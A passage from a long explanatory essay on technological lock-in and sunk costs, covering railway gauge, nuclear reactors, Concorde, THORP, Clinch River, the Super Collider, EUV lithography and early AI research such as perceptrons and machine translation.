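Laboratory results are similar. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experimental markets in 2009 and found none that stayed with an inferior product, according to the blog post Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But a short experiment leaves out the trained workers, long-lived equipment and laws that make real technologies hard to abandon.

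Puffert replies that in the cases that interest historians, nobody could foresee the payoffs. The engineer George Stephenson built early railways with the track width he knew from a mining tramway near Newcastle, and over half of the world's railways now use it. Many engineers would choose a wider track today but do not think the gains would justify converting the lines. The railways are still worse off because of an accident in Stephenson's career, though nobody made an avoidable error. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, likewise calls Liebowitz and Margolis's classification of limited use for studying history.

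The two sides largely answer different questions. Liebowitz and Margolis have the right test for deciding whether someone made a mistake, and it fits the forward-looking rule for continuing a project. It is less useful for deciding whether society ended up with a good technology, because an outcome can be very costly and still pass their test, as long as nobody foresaw the cost or could afford to reverse the choice.

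Their test also takes the cost of switching as given, although laws and institutions may have created much of it. British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons until after the Second World War. The historian Scott, whose work Puffert summarises, estimated that larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and regulations required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. After the state nationalised both the railways and the mines, the old wagons were quickly replaced.

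Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as a cheap way to make small deliveries. Scott found that few customers benefited from small deliveries. Van Vleck's lower estimate of the possible savings also assumed that the regulations and wagon ownership would stay the same. It is unknown whether changing those rules earlier would have been worth the political effort, so even this case does not clearly meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard.

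### Commitments outside the market

The coal wagons survived because of rules and property rights as well as technical convenience. The historian Thomas Hughes saw a similar mixture in the early electricity industry and called the result momentum. Manufacturers first invested in specialised factories. Colleges then taught the new engineering, research institutes formed to solve its problems, and a growing number of engineers, managers and skilled workers built their careers on the system. By then, many people had a reason to keep the system growing.

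Unruh (2000) applied this idea to fossil fuels in *Understanding carbon lock-in*. In 1885 the petrol engine looked like the least promising way to power a carriage because it was noisier, more complicated and more dangerous than steam or electricity. It won partly because petrol, then a by-product of making kerosene, was very cheap. Industry and government later adapted to it. General Motors split engine development among 22 teams, one for each subsystem. Universities set up departments of automobile and highway engineering, while cement makers, road builders and motoring clubs lobbied the American government for roads.

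Finance reinforced the pattern. Between 1952 and 1995, American companies paid for nearly 90% of their investment out of their own earnings. Most of the money therefore stayed with already successful firms, which tended to spend it on improving their existing products. Banks also preferred to lend to established firms, so a newcomer with a different technology had to find more expensive capital.

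Unruh argues that these forces explain why cleaner technologies spread slowly even where they would save money. Some economists doubt that such savings exist, because their models assume that firms would already have taken them, which implies that the cleaner options have hidden costs. Unruh cites a British study from 1980 that found cost-effective ways to cut energy use per unit of output by 20%. After Britain had adopted these, a second study in 1990 found possible cuts of another 20%. That suggests firms were missing savings, although some of the second 20% may have come from technology that did not exist in 1980.

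Governments can be even slower to change course than companies. Foxon draws on the political scientist Paul Pierson, who argued that people in power can rewrite the rules in their own favour. The effects of a policy are also often so hard to trace that mistakes are difficult to see and correct.

William Walker's *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000) draws on a study of THORP, a British plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Walker argues that large technologies need legal contracts, dedicated organisations and political backing, because nobody would invest in something so risky without them. These commitments can then keep an inferior technology in use long after its sponsors should have abandoned it, especially where producers and the state have close ties. Walker calls this entrapment and recommends paying much more attention to keeping large systems reversible.

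Entrapment adds an exit cost to the forward-looking rule. If stopping means paying compensation of *E*, a sponsor should continue when *pV* − *C* > *A* − *E*. In the earlier example, finishing the old project gained 10 and switching to the rival gained 30. If the contracts require the sponsor to pay 25 to leave, switching gains only 5, and the sponsor should finish the old project. This is not honouring a sunk cost, because the sponsor has not yet paid the 25.

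Compensation is a cost to the sponsor but income to the contractor. For society, switching is still worth 30 and finishing is worth 10, if the remaining costs reflect real work and materials. A minister may therefore be right that cancellation is too expensive for the department's budget, even though it would leave the country better off. The contract may even exist partly to make cancellation too expensive.

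Careers also create pressure to keep a technology, though this pressure doesn't appear in budgets. The chief executives Guenzel studied held on to their own takeovers for longer than their successors did, so replacing one person could weaken the attachment. A profession that has trained thousands of people in one technology can't be replaced in the same way, and its members are often the only people qualified to advise on whether to continue.

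### How light water came to dominate nuclear power

Robin Cowan's 1990 study of nuclear reactors describes a well-known case of technical and political forces working together. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In Puffert's summary of Cowan's argument, engineers adapted the design from submarine reactors. During the Cold War, its backers rushed it into civilian use because they cared more about showing that nuclear energy could serve peaceful purposes than about finding the most efficient design. Engineers then gained so much experience with light water that it became the sensible choice for each new plant.

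John Lindberg notes in Nuclear Engineering International that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate. But Admiral Hyman Rickover, a powerful figure in the US Navy's reactor programme, strongly favoured a light-water design. The main alternative, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, was less reliable when the Navy tried it in the submarine *Seawolf*. In Arthur's model, the Navy was the R-type that chose first. It chose a reactor to suit submarines, and electricity companies later found that the same design had the most experience behind it.

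Regulation strengthened the lead of light-water reactors. Lindberg explains that nuclear safety rules developed alongside these reactors, and that the detailed American rules are a particular obstacle for other designs. A company with a different kind of reactor therefore has to develop the technology and also persuade a regulator whose procedures were designed for light-water reactors.

It is hard to show that light water was the wrong choice. Cowan argued on scientific and engineering grounds that other designs might have been better with equal development, but none has received it, so nobody can check. The problems with *Seawolf* suggest that at least part of light water's lead came from technical merit.

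The early rush probably did some harm, however, because it reduced the chance to learn about the alternatives. In 1991 Cowan modelled a choice between technologies whose merits nobody knows at first. Each trial improves the technology being tried and reveals how good it is. Private buyers pay for their own trials, but everyone learns from them, so buyers may try too few options. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that a central planner could in principle correct this, which makes it one of the few cases that could meet their test for an avoidable error. Testing several designs early can be worthwhile even if most of them fail.

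A crisis does not necessarily free an industry from lock-in. Lindberg thinks a loss of confidence in light-water reactors is more likely to end nuclear power altogether than to make companies adopt a different type of reactor. When the public judges a whole field by one design, that design's failures can discredit alternatives that do not have the same faults.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why technologies are hard to steer. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time people can see its effects, it is so widespread, and so many other things depend on it, that change is slow and expensive.

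Arthur's model shows the same problem. After five purchases, a small subsidy would be enough to make B competitive again, but the sponsor has little evidence about how fast either technology will improve. After 30 purchases, everyone knows that each new buyer adds 0.5 to the value of A, but not that each would add 0.8 to B, because nobody has bought B. Waiting therefore produces good information about the established technology and almost none about its rivals, which makes it harder to judge whether a rival would have been better.

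The dilemma describes a tendency, and locked-in technologies are sometimes abandoned. Unruh calls carbon lock-in persistent but not permanent. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, add later stages to Hughes's account, in which mature systems adapt, lose control to challengers or shrink. Their examples of decline include American electric streetcars and British coal. Hughes thought it took an event as large as a war to break a system's momentum, while other historians give more weight to social movements and new regulation.

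Cowan and Hultén identified three possible ways to escape an entrenched technology: a crisis in that technology, new regulation, and a niche market where a rival can improve before it competes directly. Lindberg suggests that new kinds of reactor could start by supplying industrial heat, desalinating water or dealing with nuclear waste. Niches partly resolve Collingridge's dilemma because they let people learn about a rival before everyone has to commit to it. They work less well when the rival is useful only on a large scale.

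### Could AI deepen lock-in in science?

Scientific methods can also become hard to abandon. Researchers spend years learning them, journals rely on reviewers who use them, and funders prefer proposals that build on earlier results. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science with gradient descent, which trains neural networks by taking many small steps downhill and can settle in a valley that is not the lowest one. On this view, scientists can steadily improve their current theories and still miss a better one that they could reach only by starting somewhere else.

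Mabrok warns that AI could make this worse. If researchers use it mainly to speed up existing methods, such as standard simulations of fluid flow, those methods become more productive and researchers give up more by leaving them. In Arthur's model, this would be like raising the value that each new buyer adds to A while leaving B unchanged.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Mabrok says that the overwhelming majority of current work on AI for science reinforces existing frameworks, but gives no figures. Lu and colleagues measured how computer science research has crowded into AI, not whether biologists or physicists who use AI become more attached to their old methods.

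Mabrok also thinks AI could help scientists escape an entrenched approach. The text that AI systems learn from includes abandoned ideas, unsolved problems and failed experiments, so a system could connect an old idea with a current problem where nobody has thought to try it. One candidate for such an idea is geometric algebra, which William Clifford developed in 1878 to unify several mathematical tools used in physics. It lost out to a less general system that was easier to teach, and was little used until David Hestenes revived it in the 1960s.

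Mabrok also argues that AI has no career to protect and does not share human habits of thought. This seems too strong, because the scientific writing used to train an AI system covers successful theories far more than abandoned ones, and the people who build and use the system decide which problems it works on. Mabrok accepts that AI output will tend to stay close to existing knowledge, but expects that researchers can design systems to explore further from it.

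One of Mabrok's proposals is to make switching easier by building AI tools that translate a body of results from one mathematical framework into another, so that scientists could see which difficulties come from nature and which come from the framework. The need to retrain kept typists on QWERTY, and these tools would reduce the similar burden on researchers, who could try a rival framework without first spending years rebuilding what they already know.

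## Why were some doubtful public programmes finished and others stopped?

Contracts, laws and careers can keep a technology going long after the case for it has weakened, but governments do cancel large programmes, sometimes after spending billions. Britain and France finished the Concorde airliner, and Britain built and ran THORP, the nuclear fuel plant that William Walker studied. The US Congress stopped a supersonic airliner in 1971, the Clinch River breeder reactor in 1983 and a giant particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993. All five programmes had serious critics while they could still be stopped.

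### Concorde and the cost of leaving

Concorde gave the sunk-cost fallacy its nickname, but Britain's early attempt to leave the programme failed for a different reason. The British and French governments signed an agreement on 29 November 1962 to develop the aircraft together. Its first article, reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty*, committed them to share the work, spending and sales income equally. The agreement had no exit clause. It also did not say what would happen if one partner wanted to carry on alone, as a minister confirmed to Parliament twelve years later (Hansard, 1974).

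In October 1964 a new Labour government inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit and looked for expensive prestige projects to cancel. According to *A Treaty too Far?*, a history of the early negotiations, ministers then discovered that the Concorde agreement was a full international treaty, so Britain might face heavy penalties if it withdrew. Opponents of cancellation could argue that leaving would cost more than staying.

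In 1964 Concorde was only two years old, and its first prototype would not fly until 1969. Britain had spent little on it compared with what was still to come. The obstacle to cancelling was the penalty for withdrawing, an exit cost that ministers were right to count. If they made a mistake, it was in underestimating the cost of continuing. The two governments had estimated in 1962 that development would cost £150 million to £170 million, and it eventually cost more than £1 billion. The penalty looked larger than Britain's remaining share in 1964, but it may have been much smaller than the share Britain actually paid.

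The same government cancelled the TSR-2, a British supersonic military aircraft, in April 1965. That project had no foreign partner, which suggests that the treaty kept the other one going, though the two aircraft also served very different purposes. One partner would have owed the penalty to the other, so the two governments could have agreed to stop at any time without a penalty. The treaty protected each government if the other withdrew before the aircraft was finished, but each needed the other's consent to stop.

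Concorde worked but did not pay for itself. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* reports that 20 aircraft were built, with seven going to Air France, seven to British Airways, and six never carrying passengers. The airlines paid far less than the list price for some of theirs. Past spending may well have influenced ministers in the 1970s, when much more had been spent, but the failed attempt to withdraw in 1964 is not evidence that it did.

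### THORP

Spent fuel from a nuclear reactor contains plutonium. Reprocessing plants dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium and leftover uranium from the waste. In the 1970s the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels Ltd (BNFL) wanted to build a large one, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Windscale on the Cumbrian coast, a site later renamed Sellafield. THORP would reprocess fuel from British and foreign power stations. The main reason for wanting the plutonium was the fast breeder reactor, which runs on plutonium and can make more of it than it uses. Many engineers expected breeders to replace ordinary reactors by the end of the century.

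Forwood, MacKerron and Walker's *Endless Trouble* (2019) gives the fullest account of what followed. All three are critics of the plant, and Forwood campaigned against it locally for years, so their claims about officials' motives need more caution than their production figures.

#### Approval

A judge, Roger Parker, held a public inquiry into BNFL's proposed reprocessing plant from June to November 1977. The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that fuel from Britain's newer reactors could stay in storage because, unlike the older kind, it would not corrode in water. BNFL replied that proving this would be slow and expensive, and might leave breeder reactors short of plutonium. Parker took seriously a forecast of eight British breeders by 2001 and two more every year after that, although only a prototype existed. He dismissed the objection that BNFL was scaling up from a pilot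 plant one five-thousandth of the size. He concluded that because the country would need reprocessing "at some time", it should build the plant without delay. This does not follow, because a distant and uncertain need is usually a reason to wait.

On 15 May 1978 the Liberal leader, David Steel, asked the House of Commons to withdraw permission for the plant. He cited Concorde, and warned that Parliament would find it hard to draw back later. He lost by 224 votes to 80. Michael Heseltine, for the Conservatives, said that the irreversible decision would come only when construction started, four or five years later. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, promised that MPs would have many stages at which to review progress, but they did not return to the question for 15 years.

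BNFL signed contracts to reprocess 7,000 tons of fuel in the first ten years, about two-thirds of it from abroad, including more than a third from Japan. Overseas customers paid for most of the construction and agreed to cover BNFL's operating costs, whatever they turned out to be, plus a margin.

#### Building without a reason

By the time construction started in 1984, the original case had weakened. Nuclear power had become more expensive, energy was plentiful again, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had damaged confidence in reactors. Governments were cutting back their breeder programmes.

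Forwood and colleagues date the end of the British fast reactor programme to 1990, 1992 and 1994 in different places, probably because it ended in steps. Ministers announced in 1988 that they would stop funding the prototype at Dounreay, in Scotland, in 1994, and it shut down in March of that year. The THORP reprocessing plant cut up its first spent fuel in the same month, so it opened just as the reactors it was meant to supply disappeared. The government had known for about six years that this would happen.

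#### The last chance to stop

By 1992 the plant was complete, at a cost of £2.8 billion in 1989 prices, but it could not run until ministers authorised its radioactive discharges. Dismantling it would have been far cheaper before it started running, because nothing radioactive had yet passed through the main plant. Tom Burke, an adviser to the environment secretary and a former director of Friends of the Earth, proposed scrapping it. Under his plan, BNFL would store the customers' fuel for a fee and could supply any plutonium they needed from Britain's existing stocks.

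Officials rejected the plan. They feared that foreign customers would sue for breach of contract and demand back their shares of the £2.8 billion, and that Britain would look unreliable while it was courting Japanese car makers. Because these customers had paid for much of the construction, cancelling could have meant refunding them. That possible future cost was a reasonable ground for continuing if the claims were likely to succeed.

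The claim would probably have been smaller than officials feared. Walker says that the Japanese and German electricity companies were eager to get out of reprocessing. But German law required it until May 1994, months after Britain had approved the plant, and the Japanese companies needed somewhere to send their spent fuel. A storage deal might have suited both Britain and the companies, but each side treated the other's commitments as fixed.

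The government also helped to block the alternative. Scottish Nuclear, which ran two power stations, planned to store its fuel in dry buildings, which would have saved an estimated £45 million a year. A planning inquiry approved the idea. BNFL and the government, worried that others would follow, pressed the company until it gave up the plan. Ministers authorised THORP in December 1993.

In *Always just over the horizon*, Ridzuan Chun describes a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, whose owners completed it but never ran it commercially, because American policy turned against the trade in plutonium and the rules on safeguards and waste became stricter.

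#### The results

THORP had a design capacity of 1,200 tons a year and averaged about 400. It processed 5,045 tons in its first ten years instead of the promised 7,000. In April 2005 staff discovered that 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel had leaked from a broken pipe, probably over several months. The damage roughly halved the plant's speed after it reopened. After the initial contracts, the only new overseas business was some German work, most of which the customers cancelled. The plant closed in November 2018.

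THORP also led BNFL into further projects. After protests over shipments of pure plutonium, BNFL built a second plant to turn the material into reactor fuel before sending it back. The second plant was designed to make 120 tons a year but produced only 13.8 tons in its whole life, and it had cost £1.4 billion by the time it closed in 2011. Nobody has published a full balance sheet for THORP. BNFL had forecast a profit of £500 million in the first ten years, and the estimate for dismantling THORP is now £3.7 billion. But THORP also provided well-paid jobs in a poor region for decades.

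Walker draws five pieces of advice from the affair. The first is that early mistakes can have lasting effects. Parker's forecast justified a plant that outlived the breeders. Second, Walker warns against presuming that a project deserves approval, as the inquiry presumed BNFL's competence. Third, decision makers should understand their commitments before they make them. BNFL's contracts seemed to shield Britain from rising costs, but later prevented it from stopping. Fourth, decision makers should keep a variety of options open. Britain had committed itself to reprocessing all its spent fuel and did not try storage as well. Finally, they should think about how to get out of a project as well as how to get in.

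Walker believes this advice holds in any country and field. It has a drawback, though, which he partly concedes when he says that commitments need some entrenchment to work at all. Japanese companies are unlikely to have paid for a plant that BNFL was free to abandon.

### The American supersonic airliner

President Kennedy announced an American rival to Concorde in June 1963, a day after the airline Pan Am took options on the European aircraft. The government would pay 75% of the development cost, up to $750 million. *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976) reports that manufacturers refused to take on a quarter of the cost of such a risky project, and that the government raised its share to 90%. Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a wing that could swing back in flight, but it could not make the design work and in 1968 switched to a fixed wing much like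 the one in Lockheed's losing bid. The expected price of each aircraft rose from $10–15 million in 1963 to $60–80 million in 1971.

Critics first objected to the sonic boom, the bang people on the ground hear when an aircraft passes faster than sound. By 1970 scientists were also warning that exhaust high in the atmosphere might damage the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer. Others replied that natural variation was larger, and neither side could settle the question. Economists attacked the claims about jobs and exports. Supporters advertised 150,000 jobs, while Wassily Leontief of Harvard expected fewer than 3,000 in the near future.

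When Congress held its decisive votes on the supersonic transport programme in March 1971, the programme had cost $864 million, and supporters estimated that completing and testing two prototypes would cost another $484 million. Senator Milton Young of North Dakota argued that stopping would waste the more than $800 million already spent. The economist Paul Samuelson answered this argument in testimony recorded in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974). He said that if $800 million "thrown down the drain" was a good reason to continue, the argument would be far stronger once the government had spent $1.8 billion.

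William Magruder, who ran the programme for the government, told reporters that ending it would cost $1,100 million, according to NZPA-Reuter. Bugos reports that Congress provided $97.3 million to close it, mostly for Boeing and General Electric, and that the airlines later got back $58.5 million they had put at risk in the programme. Magruder's figure therefore makes sense only if he counted the $864 million already spent as a cost of stopping but not of continuing.

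Supporters also had a better argument, that the two prototypes could do no measurable harm and would answer the environmental questions before anyone committed to a fleet. Paying for information can be worthwhile, but Bell doubts that two aircraft with a 100-hour test programme could have provided it. Supporters also promised that royalties would repay the government after 300 sales, which assumed the fleet they were asking critics to ignore.

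The House voted to end funding for the airliner by a margin of 14, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46. The House tried to revive the programme in May, but the Senate refused. Bell sent questionnaires about the decision to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress, and concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental case would have been enough alone. The answers came three years later and from only some of the people asked, so they are suggestive at best. A change in procedure may also have mattered. Until 1971 the House could vote on such amendments without recording names, and the first successful vote against the airliner came soon after that changed.

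### Clinch River

Like THORP, the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee was justified by a forecast that the world would run short of uranium. The American nuclear authorities expected the country to have 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. By 1982 the official estimate had fallen to 105, and miners had found much more uranium. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982), a short attack on the project by a conservative think tank, made both points and added that the estimated cost had risen from $400 million to $8.8 billion. Congress's auditors gave lower totals, but still many times the original figure. Industry had capped its own contribution at $257 million in 1972, so taxpayers bore nearly all the growth.

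The economist Linda Cohen told the Los Angeles Times that the assumptions behind the Clinch River breeder reactor had clearly failed by 1975. The government kept trying to build it for another eight years and cut back other breeder research to pay for it. On that account, the project damaged the technology it was supposed to demonstrate, because it used up the money for finding a better design. President Carter could not stop the project. In a *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, he called it "premature, technically outmoded, and unnecessary" but complained that the government still had to spend $15 million a month on it.

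In *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981), the auditing office GAO came close to applying the forward-looking rule. The project had used about $1 billion. Finishing it would take another $2.2 billion, while stopping it would cost between $248 million and $422 million, not counting possible lawsuits. Two years earlier the range for stopping had been $152 million to $350 million, so waiting had made stopping more expensive. Even so, the highest estimate was less than a fifth of the cost of finishing, which contradicts the claim, common among supporters, that cancelling would cost as much as completing. GAO did see a benefit in building a breeder, because restarting later could take many years. It said Congress should build one if it wanted to keep breeders as an option, though not necessarily this one.

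The Senate saved the reactor by 49 votes to 48 in December 1982. The reactor's supporters then proposed that private investors provide $1 billion of the $2.5 billion still needed. But in October 1983, after $1.6 billion of public spending, senators refused the government's share by 56 votes to 40. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* credited an unusual coalition of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Some of them objected to the cost, and others feared that trade in plutonium would help to spread nuclear weapons. The coalition defeated the Senate's Republican leader, Howard Baker of Tennessee.

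Roger Noll, an economist, used Clinch River and the space shuttle to test a theory of why such projects last. He argues that a programme to commercialise a technology is not very attractive to politicians at first. Once it has begun, he argues, their incentives favour continuing it even after they know it is not worth the cost, and redefining its goals so that commercial use matters less. The theory fits the eight extra years well but explains the ending less well. It does not depend on sunk-cost bias, since a senator can protect jobs at home without caring what the project has already cost.

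### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was planned as the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in a tunnel about 87 kilometres around beneath Texas. Few of its critics in Congress doubted the physics. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the campaign against it, called it good science that the country could not afford.

The project's estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to $5.9 billion in 1989, when an official promised to build it for that sum or not at all, and then to just under $11 billion in 1993. By then about $2 billion had been spent and the project was a fifth complete. In the earlier example's terms, the dispute was over whether *V*, the value of the discoveries, justified spending roughly another $9 billion. The discoveries have no market price, so it is harder to judge whether cancelling was right here than at Clinch River.

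Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana came closest to making a sunk-cost argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton* reported that he listed ten years, three presidents, $2 billion and 10,000 employees, and complained that the country had lost its nerve. He was speaking after the collider's supporters had been defeated, so he may have been lamenting the decision more than arguing against it.

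The House rejected the collider by 282 votes to 143 on 19 October 1993. *Looking Back* (FYI: Science Policy News, 1993) attributes the defeat mainly to pressure to cut the federal deficit, combined with rising costs, poor accounting and the lack of foreign money. Of 113 newly elected members who voted, 81 opposed the collider. Its supporters also made a tactical mistake. House and Senate negotiators kept critics out of their meeting and restored the full budget, which angered members who had voted against the project in June.

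In the same year Congress continued to fund the space station, which had many of the same problems but supported far more jobs, spread across more of the country. A spokesman for the collider said the project was large enough to attract notice but employed too few people to outweigh the wish to end it.

Some physicists had opposed the collider because they thought it took money from other research. The American Physical Society's *October 1993* reports that the cancellation brought no increase for other areas of physics. Congress redirected that year's $640 million to closing the project down. The main beneficiary was the Large Hadron Collider in Europe, where American physicists secured a larger role and the Higgs boson, a long-sought particle, was later discovered. Critics who want to stop a programme so that its money can go to something better should therefore check who will control the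 money afterwards.

### What separated the two groups

| Programme and date of decision | Main doubt | Spent so far | Still to pay, as estimated then | What kept it going | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde, 1964 | Cost, during an economic crisis | Little | Most of the development cost | Treaty with France | Finished |
| THORP, 1993 | Few breeders left to supply | £2.8 billion | Running costs and clean-up | Foreign contracts, regional jobs | Ran until 2018 |
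| US airliner, 1971 | Profitability, environment | $864 million | $484 million for two prototypes | Rivalry with Concorde, jobs | Stopped |
| Clinch River, 1983 | Uranium no longer scarce | $1.66 billion | $2.5 billion | Jobs, Senate leader's support | Stopped |
| Super Collider, 1993 | Affordability | $2 billion | About $9 billion | Scientific value, Texan support | Stopped |

Past spending does not seem to have been the main reason programmes survived. Concorde survived when work on it had barely started, while Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner after paying nearly two-thirds of the cost of its prototypes. Senators argued that stopping would waste the money already spent, and they lost. This fits the modest sunk-cost effects that researchers find when people decide with real money, but we can't tell from it how many earlier votes such arguments helped to win.

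The cost of cancelling fits the pattern better. Britain faced claims from a foreign government if it cancelled Concorde, and from foreign customers if it cancelled THORP. In the three American cases, closing the project cost a fraction of finishing it, and the money went mainly to domestic contractors. Critics of the Super Collider complained that no other country was paying for it. Foreign partners would have lowered the American bill but made the project much harder to cancel.

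Legislators also voted on new money for the American programmes nearly every year. They had no part in running the programmes and could end them by refusing the money. THORP's customers were paying for construction, so BNFL did not need Parliament's consent between 1978 and 1992. Five programmes in three countries are too few to separate the effect of regular votes from the effect of foreign commitments. Regular votes could also be slow to stop a programme, since Clinch River survived several after its purpose had gone.

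### A programme that deserved its persistence

Chip makers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, a process called lithography, and shorter wavelengths allow finer lines. From the 1980s, researchers in Japan, the United States and Europe tried to use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, in place of the 193-nanometre light that the industry later relied on. Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by hitting 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin every second.

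In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first images made with extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print circuit patterns on chips. Ten years later the US government withdrew its funding, and a group of companies led by Intel paid American national laboratories to continue the work. The Dutch company ASML delivered prototype machines in 2006, but their light was far too weak for factory use, and manufacturers repeatedly postponed adopting the technology. Samsung and TSMC began selling chips made with it only in 2018 and 2019. Makers of the most advanced processors, including the ones used to train AI models, now depend on it.

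In 2010, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography looked much like THORP or Clinch River. The technology was decades old and far behind schedule, and its sponsors kept promising that success was near. But the need for it was growing, because manufacturers could keep using the older light only by exposing the same layer several times, which became more expensive with each generation of chips. They could also measure progress, since they knew roughly how many watts of light a factory needed and how many the latest machine produced. Future customers also kept choosing to put in more money. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC together bought 23% of ASML and promised €1.38 billion for its research. THORP's customers had signed once, around 1980, and many of them later wanted to leave.

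Success does not prove that every step was wise, because the light source might never have become strong enough. The same industry also spent heavily on X-ray lithography and 157-nanometre ultraviolet lithography, and few people outside the field know that it gave up both.

Such forgotten cases are one reason why famous failures make a poor guide. Suppose that half of all ambitious programmes eventually succeed, and that 90% of the failures and 80% of the successes run badly over budget. Learning that a programme has overrun then raises its estimated chance of failure only from 50% to about 53%. Anyone who studied only the failures would wrongly conclude that an overrun is a strong sign that a programme will fail. To judge a warning sign, we need to know how often it also appears in programmes that succeeded.

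Cancelled programmes also make the record misleading, because nobody sees how they would have turned out. Concorde's poor sales suggest that Congress was probably right to stop funding the American airliner, but we can make that comparison only because Britain and France carried on. If American officials had closed the lithography effort for good in 1996 and no company had stepped in, historians might now cite it as a programme the government was wise to stop.

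## Which AI research paths were abandoned too early or kept too long?

Historians can seldom learn what a cancelled programme would have achieved. AI is a partial exception, because researchers and funders have several times dropped an approach that others later revived. These cases offer some evidence of how well experts can tell at the time whether an approach is a mistake. On the whole, experts were right about how badly a technology was working, but much worse at predicting whether it would ever work.

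### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron, a machine that learned from examples how to sort patterns. In its simplest version, it multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. After each wrong answer it adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt proved that this procedure always finds weights that sort all the examples correctly, if such weights exist.

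His main rivals worked on symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules for a computer to manipulate. Two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, studied the cases where no suitable weights exist and published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. The simplest case is a machine that should answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* cannot be below 0. Each input alone must produce a yes, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. Since *t* is not negative, their sum is also greater than *t*, and the machine wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on, however long it is trained.

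Rosenblatt's machines were more capable than this, because they had a fixed layer of detectors that each responded to a group of points in an image. Minsky and Papert proved that these machines had limits too. A machine can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one detector is connected to every point. To tell whether a shape is in one piece, it needs detectors connected to more and more points as the image gets larger.

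A second layer of adjustable units solves the two-input problem. One inner unit can turn on when at least one input is on, and another when both are on. The output unit then turns on only if the first is active and the second is not. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the inner units, because a wrong output does not show which inner weights caused it. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that many-layered machines would prove "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Many readers later treated this judgement as if they had proved it.

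Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. He argues that once a controversy is settled, the losing side finds it harder each year to make its views seem plausible. In a later article, he maintains that the "official" story, in which researchers had to abandon neural networks, grew out of symbolic AI's rise as an institution with its own funding and authority.

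Olazaran draws on a school of sociology which holds that evidence alone can never settle a scientific dispute. That goes too far for the theorems, which are true regardless of who controls the funding, but it describes well how people accepted the guess about many layers without testing it. The field was also in trouble before the book appeared, because teams at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute had already struggled to train more than one layer.

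Rosenblatt died in 1971, and most American funding for AI went to symbolic work. A few researchers continued working on neural networks, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. In 1974 Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, described how to train a network's inner layers by working backwards from the output error to find how much each weight had contributed. Hardly anyone noticed the method, called backpropagation, until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

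Neural networks could read handwritten digits by about 1990, but they lost favour again when simpler statistical methods did as well on the small data sets then available. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep neural network trained on 1.2 million images in the ImageNet contest, which tested how well programs could label photographs. The right label was missing from the network's top five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

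The researchers trained that network for five or six days on two graphics processors, which together could do about 3 trillion calculations a second. The CDC 7600, the fastest computer of 1969, could do about 36 million, so the same training would have taken it more than a thousand years. A commenter on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that even with special-purpose machines, the silicon for a useful neural network would have been unaffordable for decades.

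A large neural network programme in the 1970s would therefore probably have failed. But backpropagation depended more on a mathematical idea than on fast computers. With a little more funding, researchers might have adopted it ten years earlier and had useful digit readers sooner. The mistake was to withdraw almost all funding when supporting a few small groups would have cost very little.

### Machine translation after ALPAC

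Machine translation began with a misleading success. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating more than 60 selected Russian sentences, using 250 words and six grammar rules. The American government then paid for about a decade of research. In October 1963 it asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and in April 1964 the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

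The ALPAC committee wrote in *Language and Machines* (1966) that machine translation research could be worth funding either as an intellectual challenge or because it promised to save money or meet a practical need. It decided that most of the funding had a practical aim, so it judged the work by current needs and costs. The government had no shortage of translators. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month.

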